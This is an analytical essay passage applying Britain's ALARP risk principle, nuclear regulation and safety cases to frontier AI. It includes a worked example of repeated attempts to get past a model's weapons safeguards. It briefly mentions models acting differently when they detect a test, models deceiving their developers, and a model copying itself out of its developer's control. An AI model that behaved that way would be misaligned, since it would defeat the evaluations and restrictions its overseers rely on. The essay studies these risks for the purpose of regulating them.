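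*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), published jointly by ONR, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) and the US NRC, sorts AI systems by how much harm a failure could do and how independently the system acts. Under its principles, an operator should identify the closest existing standards, find out where they do not fit the AI, and add safeguards to cover the gaps. The regulators state that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, and that for most AI systems, testing alone cannot provide any significant assurance of safety. The surrounding system therefore has to provide that assurance, for example through conventional equipment that keeps the AI's outputs within a safe range. ONR took the same approach to the EPR's software when it asked for a hard-wired backup. The principles are neither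 requirements nor guidance, and each regulator may still reach its own decision.

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which ONR commissioned, concludes that an AI component cannot currently be as reliable as conventional software. It could still meet the ALARP test if it removed more risk than it added and the remaining risk was tolerable. A robot that reduces workers' radiation exposure might pass even if it sometimes dropped things. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) proposes a similar comparison for any complex model in safety-critical work, weighing the benefits of its outputs against the expected harm from its errors. The argument is much weaker for a frontier model on general release, because most of its benefits are not reductions in risk, and they often go to people other than those it endangers.

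ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes two uses of AI from a second sandbox, which ran for seven months and ended in March 2026. In one, AI would examine radiographs of welds, and a human radiographer would review every film with a serious defect and a sample of the rest. The companies aimed to meet the industry's current standard, a 90 per cent chance of detecting such a defect, with 95 per cent confidence. Under the formula for statistical testing, the AI could meet it by finding 29 defects out of 29, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. The other use was sorting nuclear waste. One system under discussion detected about 80 per cent of the items it was meant to pick out, while the existing manual process sent none to the wrong place. A gamma detector without AI would therefore check each item the system picked.

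ONR found no fundamental reason why these uses would be incompatible with existing regulation. The three claims in the trial arguments were that the requirements for the system were sufficiently defined, that the system met them at the start, and that it would continue to meet them. Where the AI's reliability was uncertain, ONR favoured strict controls that the operator could relax with experience. It also expected a new assessment before an operator moved the AI to a different use. None of this is a formal regulatory position. ONR plans to write a handbook for later sandboxes and to review progress with the companies in early 2027.

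Both uses involved "narrow" models that perform one task and stop learning before installation. The first claim fails for a frontier model, because nobody can fully define what a system that answers any question is supposed to do. A nuclear operator that used such a model only to summarise maintenance records could define the requirements for that task, so for now ALARP is easier to apply to a particular use of a frontier model than to the model itself.

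### Safety cases as first-principles arguments

AI researchers began adapting safety cases to frontier models in 2024, in papers by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues. Anthropic and Google DeepMind then included safety cases in their safety frameworks, the company policies that state when a model needs stronger safeguards. AISI has published outlines of safety cases.

The argument can take several forms. In an "inability" argument, the developer tries to show that the model cannot do the harmful thing. In a "control" argument, the developer accepts that the model could do it but tries to show that restrictions would prevent it. In a "trustworthiness" argument, the developer tries to show that the model would not do it even without restrictions. Inability is the easiest to test, but it stops being true as models improve. The developer of the two Astra models could hardly argue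 that they lack the skill for a serious cyberattack, since both took over AISI's hardest simulated network. Trustworthiness is the hardest to support, because a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test. A control argument is the closest to what ONR asks for at nuclear sites, and it depends on how well the restrictions hold.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), specialists in conventional safety cases, object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that this work concentrates on the decision to release a finished model. They argue that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, not simply because it did not crash during tests. They want the safety argument to begin before training and continue until the developer withdraws the model. They also want developers to record each hazard, the steps taken to remove or reduce it, and who accepted the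 remaining risk.

This criticism is largely right for ALARP. A developer that starts its safety case after training may already have ruled out the safest options. For example, it could have left dangerous material on weapons out of the training data, but once the model has learned that material, the developer has to rely on training the model to refuse and on filtering its answers. HSE's preference for removing a hazard at source therefore applies mainly to decisions made before the model exists. But a record of careful development is weaker evidence for an AI model than for an aircraft, because aeronautical engineers know which design choices prevent which failures, while AI developers often have to train the model to find out what a choice did.

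A safety case can also become a way to justify a decision already made, as it did for the Nimrod. Feakins and colleagues report that Greenblatt, a critic of safety cases for AI, thinks they have bad "epistemic effects" and would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence collected throughout development. That is true, but a company that wants to release its model on a fixed date has the same incentives whichever kind of document it writes.

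### How doubts add up

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, asked how sure a reader could be of such an argument. They took a fragment of an inability argument about cyberattacks that had seven parts, all of which had to be true. If the parts are independent, the confidence in the whole is:

**Overall confidence = (confidence in each part)⁷**

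To be 95 per cent confident in an argument with seven parts, the reader must be about 99.3 per cent confident in each part. With 95 per cent confidence in each, confidence in the whole argument is only about 70 per cent. A full safety case might have 100 parts, and each would then need 99.95 per cent. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could be that confident in parts that depend on judgements about the future.

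Separate arguments for the same conclusion can increase confidence in it. If a developer has two independent arguments and each has a 70 per cent chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 91 per cent. The same reasoning supports having two protection systems at Sizewell B, and in both cases the calculation holds only if the failures are independent. An argument that the model lacks a skill and an argument that its safeguards would block that skill may both rely on the same testers, who may have overlooked a technique that undermines both arguments.

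Even 95 per cent confidence leaves a 1 in 20 chance that the argument does not support its conclusion. That may be acceptable when the worst outcome is a costly fraud, but it is far too high when thousands of people could die. Barrett and colleagues note that in the car and aircraft industries, standards set how much safety work each level of risk requires, but no such standard exists for frontier AI. They tried having AI models act as an expert panel to estimate the probabilities, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce but not necessarily more accurate. Their proposal to have outsiders search for flaws in the argument is more useful, because when they find a specific flaw, the developer knows what to fix.

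### Marginal risk and similar models

AI developers have their own comparative standard, marginal risk, which is the difference between the risk with a new model and the risk in some baseline situation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that many organisations rely on it but choose different baselines, such as human performance. For example, a developer might argue that its model helps a would-be poisoner no more than a textbook does.

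The main objection, which the same review attributes to Alaga and Chen, is that total risk can rise unnoticed if the baseline keeps moving. If each new model is 10 per cent riskier than the one before, each increase looks small, but the risk more than triples after 12 releases. Two companies can also each justify a dangerous model by comparing it with the other's. Hy4Heat avoided this problem because its baseline was today's natural gas, which has a known accident record and was not getting steadily more dangerous.

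A developer can still legitimately use marginal risk in an ALARP argument. If an attacker could get equally good help elsewhere, a new safeguard on one model would prevent little harm, so its cost might be grossly disproportionate. But the developer has to show that the other source is as good and as easy to use. It must also make this case for each safeguard separately, because a cheap safeguard could still be useful even if the model adds little risk overall.

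The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) contains a stricter comparison. Developers can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Under it, a developer does not need outside evaluators for a particular risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, usually one whose risks it has already assessed in full and judged acceptable. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must also score no more than negligibly higher on relevant tests of ability and have no known difference in design or safeguards that would increase the risk.

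These conditions resemble ONR's treatment of a small change to an existing plant, and they make it harder to present a series of increases as no change. They are useful for a cheaper or smaller version of a model that the developer knows well. The provision is least useful for models that advance the frontier, because they will normally score higher than their predecessors, and these are the models that most need evidence. Any mistake in the assessment of the reference model also carries over to the new model.

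### Limited release and outside evaluators

A developer can imitate the stages of a reactor assessment by giving a new model first to its own staff, then to selected customers, and finally to everyone. This helps only if the developer decides beforehand what result would stop the next stage. The developer must also be able to return to an earlier stage. It can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but once it publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy.

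Early stages reveal common problems much better than rare ones. If selected customers hold a million conversations with no serious incident, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about three in a million. At that rate, a billion conversations after general release could produce 3,000 incidents. The calculation assumes that the developer would notice every incident and that later users would behave like the first ones. Customers who have passed an identity check are unlikely to include many criminals, so their good behaviour is weak evidence about misuse. Like the volunteers in Fife, they mainly help to find faults that occur in normal use.

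Outside evaluators can find errors that the developer overlooked or had a reason not to look for. The EU code normally requires them, with the exception for similar models. Their review is most useful if they can test the model with its safeguards on and off, see how the developer reached its conclusions, and publish unfavourable results. As with reactor software, it also helps if they use methods the developer did not, because repeating the developer's tests mainly confirms that the developer reported them correctly.

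### When shared habits become good practice

Leading developers already have many practices in common, such as testing models for dangerous abilities before release, training them to refuse certain requests, monitoring their use and publishing safety test results. But common practice is not enough for HSE, which also requires a well-defined method, consultation, and evidence that the method strikes the right balance between risk, cost and feasibility.

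Company safety frameworks do poorly on these conditions. Most rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. These thresholds determine when the company should act, but not how much risk may remain afterwards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 4 per cent for setting a risk tolerance, because the developer promised to bring risks to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level without defining either word. An inspector could not use such a framework to check whether another company had done enough. The frameworks also deal mostly with finished models, whereas HSE looks first for ways to remove the hazard.

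The EU code comes closer. Independent experts drafted it after consulting developers, academics and civil society groups, and the AI Act allows developers to rely on it to demonstrate compliance until formal European standards exist. This gives it some legal weight, though less than a British Approved Code of Practice has. The code also leaves each developer to define the level of risk it considers acceptable, whereas a pressure-vessel code is useful because its drafters have already decided how thick the steel must be. The EU code is therefore better evidence of good practice in assessing a model than in making one safe.

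One objection is that a few competing firms writing their own standard could agree on whatever they already do, or on something too expensive for smaller rivals to afford. They may also share a blind spot, in which case their agreement adds no reassurance. But industry bodies write much of the good practice in other fields, and the British gas industry developed its own pipeline code. This is acceptable because HSE examines such standards before it recognises them, and because years of operation expose their mistakes.

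No regulator has the job of doing this examination for frontier AI, and its methods change before a long record can build up. Even for narrow AI at nuclear sites, ONR describes good practice as still emerging and without extensive use and regulatory scrutiny so far. *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, ONR's page introducing its latest research, refers to the technology's "low level of maturity".

Individual methods are more likely to be recognised as good practice one at a time than as a whole framework. Protecting a model's weights from theft is a good early candidate, because it can draw on long experience of computer security and does not depend on how the model works internally. A method for blocking requests for help with weapons could follow, if it worked on several generations of models and outsiders had tried to defeat it. Somebody other than the developers would still have to judge whether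 reducing the remaining risk further was worth the cost. A method for ensuring that a model never deceives its developer is much further from recognition, because nobody has a dependable test of whether such a method works.

### A three-month delay

Suppose a developer has finished a new model that could help someone plan a chemical attack. In tests, its safeguards let through 5 per cent of attempts to get this help. Engineers could reduce the figure to 1 per cent, but the work would take three months and cost £10 million. The old model would stay on sale during the delay, so the company would lose only the extra profit from the new one, which it puts at £40 million a month. The total cost would be £130 million. These figures are invented.

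The developer can fill in only some of the terms in the cost-benefit formula:

| Term | What the developer can supply |
|---|---|
| Cost of the measure | £130 million, from its own accounts and forecasts |
| Time in service | About a year, if a newer model then replaces this one |
| Value of preventing a death | £2,264,000, from HSE |
| Disproportion factor | A judgement, perhaps 10 for such a serious hazard |
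| Share of risk removed | A partial answer, from tests of the safeguards |
| Frequency of attacks | No defensible figure |
| Deaths per attack | Scenarios only |

The share of risk removed looks like 80 per cent, since the failure rate would fall from 5 to 1 per cent. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, then:

**Chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

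| Attempts | Success with present safeguards | Success with stronger safeguards | Share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 76% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% | 57% |
| 500 | Almost 100% | 99% | Less than 1% |

The benefit of the delay therefore depends on how persistent attackers are and whether the company stops them. It would fall further if attackers could use another company's model instead.

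With a factor of 10, the developer must spend up to £22.64 million for each death it expects to prevent, so the delay is compulsory if it would prevent at least 5.7 deaths on average. If attackers make 50 attempts each, the delay meets that threshold when misuse would otherwise cause about 10 or more deaths on average during the year. A 1 per cent chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people would be enough, as would a 1 in 100,000 chance of one that kills a million. Nobody can say with any confidence whether the true risk is above or below that level. Historical records of chemical attacks can help set a lower bound, but those attackers did not have this kind of help.

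The developer still has to compare its options. Following ONR's method, it should start with the safest, which is not to release the model, and justify each step away from it. It could release the model only to customers whose identity it has checked, or remove the dangerous knowledge from the version on general sale. It could also suspend any account after ten suspicious requests. The table shows that if this limited attackers to ten attempts each, 40 per cent of them would succeed against the present safeguards, about the same share as would succeed against the stronger safeguards with 50 attempts each. Account limits would not require a three-month delay, but attackers could get around them by opening new accounts, so the developer would have to test how easy that is.

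HSE's approach to precaution favours the delay, because serious harm is plausible here and the uncertainty is too great to rule it out. The developer should hold back general release until the safeguards are stronger, unless it can show that a cheaper combination of measures works as well. In the meantime, it could probably justify supplying the model to customers it has checked, which would also reduce the cost of the delay.

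ALARP concerns the risk from the dutyholder's own business, so a developer could not justify avoiding the delay by arguing that its customers would move to a less careful rival and the world would become more dangerous. A regulator that accepted this argument from one company would have to accept it from all of them. The argument better supports applying the same rule to every developer than exempting one.

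### Whether ALARP assumes too much

Some people would reject an ALARP demonstration because they think nobody should build frontier AI models. In their view, asking whether a developer has taken every reasonable precaution assumes that building them is acceptable. They have a point about the gross disproportion test, which lets an activity continue once no worthwhile precautions remain.

But HSE's framework also normally forbids risks above an upper limit, which is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year for members of the public. If an accident would kill everyone, each person's chance of dying in it is the same as the chance that it happens, so this limit alone would make it intolerable if it were expected more than once in 10,000 years. HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people, which is once in 5,000 years for 50 deaths. If the permitted frequency fell in proportion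 to the number of deaths, this limit would be far stricter, and an accident that killed 8 billion people would have to be rarer than once in 800 billion years. HSE never intended its figure for such a case, and no evidence could establish so low a frequency.

Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity of the harm would appear infinite. They suggest that ALARP eases this problem because a developer may stop when further precautions would be grossly disproportionate. But if the harm really is infinite, no finite cost could be disproportionate to it. Counting only the people now alive makes the harm finite but still very large. Using HSE's value of preventing a fatality and a disproportion factor of 10, a developer would have to spend up to £181 billion to remove a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion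 people. ALARP would therefore require enormous precautions even against very unlikely catastrophes, and a company's lack of money would not excuse it from taking them.

So the framework does not presuppose that frontier AI is tolerable. But an upper limit has little effect if nobody can tell whether a model exceeds it, so a developer that sets a limit also needs a credible way to show that its model is below it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) found that no developer had explicitly set a tolerance in terms of probability and severity, and recommends that developers eventually do so. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that tests of a model's abilities do not necessarily replace an estimate of risk.

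A regulator can sometimes make a decision without estimating the yearly chance of a catastrophe, as HSE's nuclear inspectors did when they ruled out licensing a reactor like Chernobyl's. A regulator with similar powers over AI could refuse any model that was able to copy itself out of its developer's control, unless the developer showed that its restrictions would hold. The developer would then have to show that a particular set of restrictions would contain a particular model, which is much easier to test than the yearly chance of a catastrophe.
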